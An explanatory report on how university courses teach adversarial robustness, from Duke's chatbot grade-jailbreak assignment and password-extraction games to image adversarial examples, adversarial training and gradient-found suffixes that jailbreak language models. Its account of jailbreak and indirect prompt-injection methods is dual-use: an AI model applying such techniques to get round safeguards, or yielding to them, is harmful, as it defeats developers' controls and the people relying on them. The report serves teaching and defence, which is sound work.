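# What students learn about adversarial robustness from attacking language models

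## What a jailbreak exercise involves

In a jailbreak exercise, students try to get a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to do something its developer has told or trained it not to do. Teachers of computer security and AI safety use these exercises to introduce adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Some exercises require only a web browser, while others require programming and a fair amount of mathematics.

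"Hack Your Grade" is a browser-based assignment at Duke University in which students try to get an A from a chatbot that has been instructed not to give one. Brinnae Bent, who teaches AI and cybersecurity there, built the simple app on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In an interview published by OpenAI, Bent describes how a session might start: a student asks for an A, the chatbot offers a 75, and the student asks again and gets a 78. The final mark the chatbot assigns is the student's real mark for the assignment. Duke University's *Pushing Boundaries* (2025) describes the assignment as gamified learning. Language models have also marked ordinary coursework. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on a course at National Taiwan University in which GPT-4 marked the assignments of 1,028 students.

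The student at Duke makes a request, is refused, guesses why, changes the wording and tries again. One guess might be that the chatbot refuses a bare demand but would accept one with a justification, so the student describes the effort they put in. Another is that the rule holds only while the chatbot is playing the strict grader, so the student proposes a different role. A third is that the rule may stop the chatbot from stating a high mark outright but not from giving one as the result of a sum. Bent's students tried all of these approaches, as well as simple persistence. Bent says that there is no single right answer and that students have to "test, observe, revise, and try again".

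Each new message is therefore a small experiment on the model. Knowing what the model does between receiving a message and answering it helps show how much a student can learn from such an experiment.

### How a language model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Zhong, in *Pretraining Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, reduces the model to its core: the input is the text so far, and the output is a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text, a cycle that Wollowski (2024), in *Large Language Models*, also describes for students. Write x for everything the model has in front of it before the reply begins, and y₁, y₂, …, yₘ for the tokens of the reply. Then the probability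 of the whole reply is

P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given".

So the model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other reply, and training has made refusals very probable after certain kinds of text. (An application may add separate filters around the model.) A student who rewords a request changes x, and with it every factor on the right-hand side. The early tokens of the reply matter a great deal because all the later ones depend on them. Cakar, a student who took notes on a Harvard lecture, records in *CS 2881r Week 3 Adversarial Robustness* that a model that has begun its reply with "Okay" is unlikely to switch to a refusal.

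Chance also affects whether an attack succeeds. Suppose a wording gets the forbidden answer 2% of the time. A student who tries it once will almost certainly see a refusal and may abandon it. A student who tries it 50 times, in a fresh conversation each time, has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of seeing at least one success. A single refusal or success is therefore weak evidence of how often a wording works.

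### Where the refusals come from

The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), attributes most of what the model learns about language and the world to this task. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that the model also gains some abilities that the developer does not want.

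Instruction training comes next and turns a model that predicts internet text into one that answers questions. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate it with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The developer first trains the model on a fairly small set of well-written assistant replies. People then compare different replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

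Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. It can use the same methods as instruction training, but with example replies that decline and comparisons that favor the safer reply. The two are worth distinguishing because they can conflict, even when a developer runs them together. Safety training also comes late and uses far less text than pretraining, and the abilities from pretraining may remain afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers as trying to recover or re-enable what this later training suppressed.

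Bent's rule against A's comes from the system prompt, not from any of these stages. The system prompt contains the developer's instructions, which the software places before the user's messages. It adds text to the front of x and does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Chat software marks which part came from the developer and which from the user, but the model receives both in a single sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. Even with the markings, models cannot reliably tell their own privileged text from text that a user typed, according to research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that Willison (2026) discusses.

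### Jailbreak or prompt injection?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions over those of its developer or user. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it to mean jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his test, which counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. The injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when the attacker plants it in a web page or document that the model will read later.

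By this test, "Hack Your Grade" is a prompt-injection exercise. Bent used a system prompt to tell GPT-4o mini to withhold A's from Duke students, which OpenAI had not trained it to do, and the students' messages compete with that instruction. Most games about secret words are prompt-injection exercises too. Usage varies, however. Vassilev and colleagues also count bypassing a system prompt's restrictions as a jailbreak, and the University of Edinburgh's *Case Studies in AI Ethics* (2026) puts both terms under one heading. This report uses "jailbreak exercise", the common name, for the whole family. But the difference still matters, because students can conclude rather little about months of safety training from beating a one-line instruction written by a lecturer.

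Security courses deal with this sort of confusion by asking for a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Vasanta Chaganti lists threat models first among the learning goals of an autumn 2026 seminar at Swarthmore College, and advises students to note the threat model of every paper they read. In the threat model for "Hack Your Grade", the attacker wants an A, knows the chatbot resists giving one, and may change only their own messages.

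The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of target requests on which the attack succeeds. The two rates can differ greatly. In the example above, the wording that succeeds on 2% of attempts would succeed at least once on about 64% of targets if given 50 attempts at each.

A contest in Taiwan shows why such a success rate can be hard to interpret. In *Hands-On Training Framework for Prompt Injection Exploits in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave ten teams five challenges, each with a secret string called a flag. The teams sent 1,126 queries over seven hours, and the platform kept the flag hidden in 88.8% of cases, so about 126 queries (11.2%) succeeded. With ten teams and five challenges, there were 50 flags to win, so 126 successes could mean that every team took every flag or that a few teams took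 the same ones repeatedly. In three of the five challenges, the system prompt also told the model to release the flag under some condition, such as the player guessing the right number, so a player could succeed without attacking the model.

### Three formats

Guarding and extracting a secret word is probably the easiest format to run. The best-known version is Gandalf, a public web game from the security company Lakera. Berkeley's computer security course, CS 161 (2025), sends its students to it. In one version documented in *Gandalf the Red* (2025), the system prompt contains the password and an instruction not to encode it, translate it or turn it into an anagram. A second model judges whether each reply gives the password away. Deciding what counts as a leak takes some judgement, because a simple search for the word would miss a reply that spelled it backwards. Other teachers have students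 play both sides. *A Data Investigation* describes a tournament at IIT Madras in which 785 students each had to write one attack and one defence. The title of *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) suggests that models are still poor at keeping such secrets.

In the sandboxed chatbot format, students try to make the model behave in a particular way. Duke's assignment and the *Hands-on Exercise* from Mila, the Quebec AI institute, both use this format. A student picks a difficulty level, writes a prompt meant to produce a specified response, and has the system check the result. If the response doesn't match, the student refines the prompt and tries again. More ambitious sandboxes contain a whole application. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) gives students an agent, a model that can use software tools, with one tool for searching documents and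 another for running commands on a computer. Neither tool checks what passes through it. Students plant text in a document and watch it pass through the search tool into the model and come out as a command, which makes indirect prompt injection much less abstract.

In the third format, students write attack code, usually against a small open model, whose weights anyone can download. The AI Security Guide from XLab, a group at the University of Chicago, consists of short explanations of research papers, many with a coding notebook in which students reproduce a paper's main result on a small scale. It covers attacks on image classifiers before attacks on language models. XLab expects students to learn to turn a published algorithm into working code and to follow the mathematics behind it. Courses in this format therefore have higher entry requirements, though UCSD's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative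 AI* (2025) begins with a refresher on deep learning.

Attack code doesn't have to aim at anything harmful. For a Harvard course, Barak (2025), in *CS 2881R*, scheduled an experiment in which a red team builds attacks and a blue team studies how well the model withstands them. The students who ran it, Hahami, Jain and Ibrahimović, in *Week 3*, tried to make the model answer "42" to every question. They attached their learned adversarial text to 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, sent the results to OpenAI's o3-mini at low and high reasoning settings, and measured the percentage of attacks that produced a 42. When asked who Raúl Alfonsín's first minister of labour was, the model answered 42 at the low setting and gave a person's name at the high one.

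Sandboxes and downloaded models are also safer legally. Chaganti forbids students from trying any technique from the course on a system unless they own it or have written permission to test it, and warns that unauthorised testing of live services, including public language models, can breach the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

### What the student gets to see

The formats differ most in how much they reveal about a failed attempt. In a secret-word game or a sandbox, the student normally sees only the replies. Suppose one wording gives the desired reply a probability of 0.1% and another raises that to 1%. The student will very likely see two refusals and learn nothing, although the second wording was ten times as likely to work. Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens, and these often let the student see that an attempt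 is getting closer before it works. "Hack Your Grade" falls somewhere in between, because a move from 75 to 78 also hints at progress. That may be part of why it is a good first exercise.

With the full weights, a student can compute gradients as well. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how quickly the probability of a chosen reply would change as each number changes. The student's program can use this to pick out promising substitutions and test those instead of guessing at a better wording. According to Cakar, Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who lectured to the Harvard class, said that gradients help a lot and that an attacker without them can estimate them by sending the model many queries.

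This access also affects what a student is likely to learn. A student who talks a chatbot into giving them an A can explain the result as persuasion, but one who watches a program assemble a string of apparent nonsense that gets the same result needs another explanation.

### Four lessons and two questions

Teachers hope that students will come away from these exercises with four ideas:

- The space of possible inputs is too large to test, so a model that passes every test may still fail on an input that nobody tried.
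- Safety training covers less ground than the model's abilities, so the model can understand and act on some requests that its training in refusal never reached; researchers call this mismatched generalization.
- Refusal competes with other goals that training instilled, such as following instructions, and an attacker can set one against another; the term for this is competing objectives.
- Image classifiers showed related weaknesses years earlier, when researchers found that they could make a classifier go wrong by changing a picture too little for a person to notice.

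Each of these ideas raises two questions: whether it is true of language models, and whether students learn it by attacking one. Experiments on models can answer the first, whoever runs them. To answer the second, someone has to test the students, ideally before and after the exercise. Bent reports that students found "Hack Your Grade" fun and said it helped them think like a hacker and understand the limitations of models. That is encouraging, but it is an instructor's summary of what students said about themselves. A student who got an A out of the chatbot through persistence alone might say the same and be unable to state any of the four ideas.

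## Adversarial examples in image classifiers

An image classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels, and gives a probability for each label in a fixed set, such as "dog" or "ship". During training, software adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low probability. By 2013 neural networks trained this way were the best image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that barely visible changes to a picture could make such a network mislabel it. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

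### The 2013 experiment

Szegedy and colleagues turned training around: they kept the weights fixed and adjusted the picture. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and the last condition keeps the result a valid picture. This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they instead minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), which penalises both a large change and a low probability for the wrong label. They searched for a value of c that gave a small change that still made the classifier choose the wrong label.

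"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) describes small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. It reports finding such changes for every picture tried, on networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, on AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, and on a network with about a billion weights trained on images from YouTube. In one randomly chosen set of photographs, AlexNet gave the right label before the change and "ostrich" after it. The average change over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

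Researchers had assumed that a classifier that does well on new pictures will also do well on near-copies of pictures it gets right. This is roughly true for random changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to some digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. Almost every picture therefore has misclassified inputs very close to it, but random sampling hardly ever finds them, and ordinary test sets had not revealed the problem. Overfitting to one training set does not fully explain these errors, because many of the altered pictures also fooled networks trained on different data (called transfer, covered in the next section).

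### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Researchers had first guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme non-linearity.

Take a classifier that computes a score by multiplying each of its n inputs by a weight and adding up the results: s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. In symbols, the change is ε sign(w), and it shifts the score by

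ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. Suppose m is 0.1 and ε is 0.01. With 1,000 inputs, the shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. If the score feeds the usual logistic function, that is enough to take a probability from 73% to 50%. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and there the shift is about 150, which would swamp almost any score. No single value has changed by more than 0.01 in either case.

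Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.1 and each of the 150,528 values moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.4. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw with noisy digits. The comparison between small and large images assumes that weights stay the same size as the number of inputs grows, but training may well produce smaller ones. So the arithmetic shows how imperceptible changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't show that a classifier of large images must be 150 times as fragile.

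A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance it may be nearly so. Write L(x, y) for the loss on a picture x with correct label y, and g for the gradient of that loss, with one entry for each pixel value. For a small change η,

L(x + η, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁η₁ + … + gₙηₙ

The sum has the same form as the linear score, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the same choice makes it as large as possible:

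η = ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where ∇ₓL is another way of writing g. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. A pixel value with a tiny gradient moves just as far as one with a large gradient, because the limit applies to each value separately and the attacker gains nothing by holding back. The method is fast because backpropagation, the calculation that training already uses, gives the whole gradient in one pass. The 2013 method needed a long search for each picture.

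The attack also worked well. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which people can see but can still read the digits through. A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on the altered ones. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

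The success of a single straight step is decent evidence for the linear explanation, but a more direct test found evidence against it. Many networks are built from pieces that are each exactly linear, and the explanation assumes that a picture and its attacked version lie in the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different pieces, and that the network bends more along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. Small changes to many pixels still add up, but if the network bends along the way, a gradient computed at the starting picture gradually becomes less accurate, and an attacker should do better by recomputing it.

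### Taking several steps

Projected gradient descent does just that. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the picture and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is a step size smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves the result back to the nearest allowed picture. When the limit applies to each value separately, projection is only clipping. If a pixel value was 100 in the original and the limit is 8, then a step from 107 to 109 ends up at 108. (The method climbs the loss, despite its name, which comes from treating it as descent on the negative loss.)

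Extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network that they had trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and horses. The network kept 56.1% accuracy against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The final losses were all very similar, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

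Accuracy against projected gradient descent can somewhat overstate a classifier's robustness. Researchers now usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that can find many adversarial examples projected gradient descent misses. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports one defended classifier with 51.31% accuracy against 50 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.43% against AutoAttack.

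Students can write the basic attack in a few lines. In outline, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a limit of 8:

```
x_adv = x + random values between -8 and 8
repeat for a chosen number of steps:
    g     = gradient of loss(model(x_adv), y) with respect to x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + step * sign(g)
    x_adv = clip x_adv to between x - 8 and x + 8
    x_adv = clip x_adv to between 0 and 255
```

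National Taiwan University's *Homework 1* (2024) gives students 500 pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and the same limit of 8. Any wrong label counts as a success. The course staff test the pictures on five classifiers from a public collection, possibly with preprocessing added as a defence. The assignment doesn't name the five, so students can't compute their gradients. They can run the loop on substitutes from the same collection and hope the pictures also fool the hidden classifiers. They might average the loss over several substitutes so that the attack doesn't depend on the quirks of one.

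Half the marks are for lowering the classifiers' accuracy, and half are for a report of up to four pages, in which students can explain why they chose their methods and describe their own experiments. A student who downloads a working attack without understanding it will probably do badly on the report. UC San Diego has students do a smaller version in class. Its autumn 2025 schedule listed a gradient attack on an image classifier for 21 October and an attempt to jailbreak a chatbot called TritonGPT for 23 October.

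### Training on attacks

One way to make a classifier more robust is to train it on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues tried this, but their attack was too slow for large experiments. The fast gradient sign method let Goodfellow and colleagues generate new adversarial examples throughout training. They weighted the losses on original and attacked digits equally, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on original digits also fell slightly. When an attack did succeed, the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

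Random noise was no substitute for adversarial examples in training. A network trained on digits with each pixel randomly moved up or down by the same amount still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits.

Mądry and colleagues wrote down the problem that adversarial training tries to solve:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ is larger than ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and E for the average over pictures and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change δ that most increases the loss on a given picture. The developer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the developer could get this worst-case loss close to zero for every picture, no allowed attack would succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

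Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so each training step approximates it by running projected gradient descent on a batch of pictures to find strong attacks, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. Changing the weights also changes which attack is worst, so this adjustment might not make progress on the whole problem. Danskin's theorem shows that it does for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst-case picture is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth and the attacks are only approximately the worst, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily anyway.

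"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples had 87.3% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 45.8% under the strongest attack tested. With ordinary training, the same kind of network had 95.2% accuracy on ordinary pictures. Network size mattered a lot in adversarial training. The network has to classify every point in a small box around each picture correctly, which takes a more complicated boundary between classes than classifying only the pictures themselves. The smallest networks trained this way assigned one label to everything.

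The attack used in training also has to be strong. A network trained on a one-step attack can learn to resist that attack while remaining vulnerable to others, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that one-step training with a limit of 8/255 (8 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale) produced a classifier with 84.89% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 0.00% under AutoAttack. A developer who tested it only with the training attack could easily have thought it was secure.

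Avoiding this takes a lot of computation, because the usual ten-step attack makes each round of training require about nine times as much. Faster methods are improving but remain fragile. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a fast method that collapses in about half of its runs. With the safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a fairly small network reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

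### Patterns that people cannot see

None of this explains why ordinary training produces such fragile classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the fragile patterns are in the data, and that classifiers learn them because they help predict the label.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

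E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on ordinary images but stops doing so when an attacker makes small changes to them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor furriness over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well. An attacker can then change the texture without visibly changing the dog.

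To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the non-robust features pointed to the right answer:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, say a dog, they picked a target label, say "cat".
3. They made a small adversarial change so that the classifier labelled the dog "cat".
4. They stored the altered picture with the label "cat". To a person, it is a picture of a dog with the wrong label.
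5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on nothing but these pictures.
6. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered pictures with correct labels.

The new classifier got 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures right when the target labels were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. It should have learned nothing useful if adversarial changes were meaningless noise.

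There is some evidence that a little of the visible "cat" shape leaked into the pictures along with the change. The second version of the experiment deals with this by making the target depend on the original class, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat". Because visible shapes now predicted the wrong label perfectly, a classifier that relied on them would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%, both far above chance.

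This is strong evidence that at least some adversarial changes carry information about the classes. It also suggests that adversarial training lowers accuracy because it stops the classifier from using patterns that helped it classify images.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They altered training pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust classifier. This result has replicated less well. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a classifier kept 42.2% accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Evidently, a network can still find new fragile patterns in the cleaned data.

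### Rival explanations

Some adversarial examples clearly don't work through useful features, and Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that they all do. Crawford and colleagues separated the two kinds by training four more copies of a network from different random starting weights. If an attack on the first network also shifts the copies' predictions, it has probably changed something real in the data. If the copies' predictions barely change, the attack has found a flaw specific to the first network, which they call an adversarial bug. By their loosest cutoff, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network were bugs at a perturbation size of 3/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255.

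The bugs behaved differently in other ways. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with attacks designed not to affect the copies, the new classifiers scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about chance. Small rotations, crops, flips and colour shifts undid about 86% of these attacks, but under 5% of ordinary ones. So both sides were right about some attacks, and the proportion of each kind depends on how much the attacker may change the image.

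Researchers also dispute how real the useful features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network could learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. The paper concludes that they fail this harder test. People may also be able to see more than the 2019 account implies. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averages the perturbations computed for the same picture on many different networks. Much of the noise cancels, and recognisable shapes appear, including a frog.

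A more recent account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), starts from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activity and has more features than dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary pictures, where few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly change many features that all affect the same target, and the effects add up. In the linear explanation, small changes to pixels add up in much the same way.

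Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 internal units. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly. A tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features made smaller errors on the robust versions, which is what less superposition would produce. They could not change superposition in ResNet18 to see whether robustness changed too, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from toy networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops a similar account, also with toy models.

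The relabelling experiment can't distinguish this view from that of Ilyas and colleagues. If an attack works by activating a jumble of useful features, a classifier trained on attacked pictures should learn something about those features under either account. The two accounts may be compatible, with one describing which patterns in the data are fragile and the other how a network becomes sensitive to them.

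### The price of robustness and the current record

Papers on robust classifiers usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but not the accuracy of an ordinary classifier for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. The 98 CIFAR-10 models with the 8/255 limit average 87.49% on ordinary pictures, about 12 points below the best ordinary classifier. Much of that gap is due to newer and better network designs, so it is fairer to compare each robust model with the same design trained normally. By that comparison, the robust models average 7.6 points lower, although Bunzel had to use figures for a closely related design for more than half of them. The gap is 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, or 14.0 counting only exact design matches, and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, with a limit of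 4/255.

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.28%, from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). It remained the highest in Bunzel's comparison of July 2026, where the newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024. The accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, for an attacker who wants any wrong label, has full access to the network, and may change every colour value in the picture by up to 8/255. *MeanSparse* modifies an adversarially trained network without further training. Wherever an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the modified network uses the average instead. This removes small variations that carry little information about the picture but that an attacker can exploit.

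They started from a very large network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It had reached 73.71% after training on 500 million pictures, most of them synthetic.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack (8/255) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford and colleagues | ordinary | 94.1% | 0.7% | projected gradient descent, 100 steps |
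| Mądry and colleagues | adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% | projected gradient descent, 20 steps |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | adversarial | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| Amini and colleagues | adversarial, then modified | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack |

The improvement since 2017 is larger than it appears in the table, because AutoAttack is the harder test. The result is still modest for such an easy task. The images are tiny and fall into ten classes, and the best ordinary classifiers label 99.5% of them correctly. After a decade of work, an attacker can still make the best-defended classifier mislabel about a quarter of the images.

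More computing power alone won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained over 200 combinations of network and dataset and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% accuracy on adversarial images, and reaching that level would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

The ceiling may be due as much to the test as to the networks. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their classifier got wrong, and often misclassified them too. Assuming they would have classified all the others correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. They judged 727 of the pictures to be invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or turned it into something else. Without those, their classifier's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three judges from the same laboratory is a small sample,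 but it seems that an attack limited to 8/255 can sometimes change the right answer on pictures this small.

A classifier trained to resist attacks under one limit can lose much of its protection when the attacker works under a different one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attacks that may change only 20 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 1,024 pixels, but may change those a great deal. Strong attacks of this kind made a classifier trained for the 8/255 limit mislabel most of the test pictures.

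## What carries over from images to language models

Students in UCSD's course on generative AI safety attacked an image classifier on a Tuesday and TritonGPT, the campus chatbot, that Thursday. In the second session's lecture, *Lecture 8 Jailbreaking and Prompt Injection*, Wang (2025) asked which ideas from the session on images might still work on text.

Tuesday's image attack code would not run against Thursday's language model. The code changes each pixel value slightly, but a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. It also needs the model's gradients, which a chat window doesn't provide. Researchers have partly solved both problems for attackers, but adapting the defences to language models has been harder.

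### Text has no small steps

An attacker can only swap one token for another. The gradient describes the effect of small changes to the numbers that represent a token, and such a change almost never produces the numbers for another token.

The gradient is still of some use. Let a be the numbers for the current token, b the numbers for a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss at that position, where the loss is low if the attacker's chosen reply is probable. Then

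loss after the swap ≈ loss before the swap + g · (b − a)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The fast gradient sign method uses the same approximation. With a picture, the attacker keeps it accurate by taking a small step. With text, the step is the whole distance from one token to another, and the estimate can be badly wrong. So gradients can give a rough ranking of possible changes, but only running the model shows which ones help.

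In early 2023 this didn't seem to be enough. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried two existing text attacks on Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training. The better one made Vicuna produce the target toxic words in at most 8% of cases. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they tested the attacks on puzzles known to have solutions. They used brute force to find short strings that made GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, produce a very unlikely next token, then gave the attacks the same task. The better attack solved 11% of the puzzles, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

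Carlini and colleagues also attacked chatbots that accept pictures. One of these, Mini GPT-4, feeds the picture through an image network into Vicuna, whose weights are unchanged. Projected gradient descent on the picture produced the toxic text every time, on every model they tried. A picture gives the attacker far more freedom than 30 tokens of text do, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, the result suggests that Vicuna had resisted the text attacks mostly because text is hard to search. They conjectured that a better search would break text-only models too.

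In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used gradients to find suffixes, which are strings of apparent nonsense added to the end of a request. On a test that required the model to produce an exact target string, their method succeeded on Vicuna in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for the best earlier method. The method mostly used existing techniques, and a fairly small change to the search made a large difference.

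### Larger models are harder to attack this way

Later tests have mostly found that attacks succeed less often on larger models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models, using GPT-4o to judge whether the replies were harmful. The attack succeeded on 62.6% of requests to a model with 0.5 billion weights, 39.9% for one with 1 billion, and 4.0% for one with 20 billion. But the three models came from different developers, so better safety training could explain the difference as easily as size.

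*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) compares models within one family, Google's Gemma. It reports that attack success fell as model size increased and was negligible at 12 billion weights. The smallest model became incoherent under attack, so its score means little.

Size doesn't seem to help on every task, though. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured how quickly an attack's success rate rises as the attacker uses more computing power, relative to the amount used to pretrain the model. Among the Pythia models, the success rate generally rose more slowly for larger models on tasks such as detecting spam. Size made almost no difference on two artificial tasks, one about matching passwords and the other about the lengths of words.

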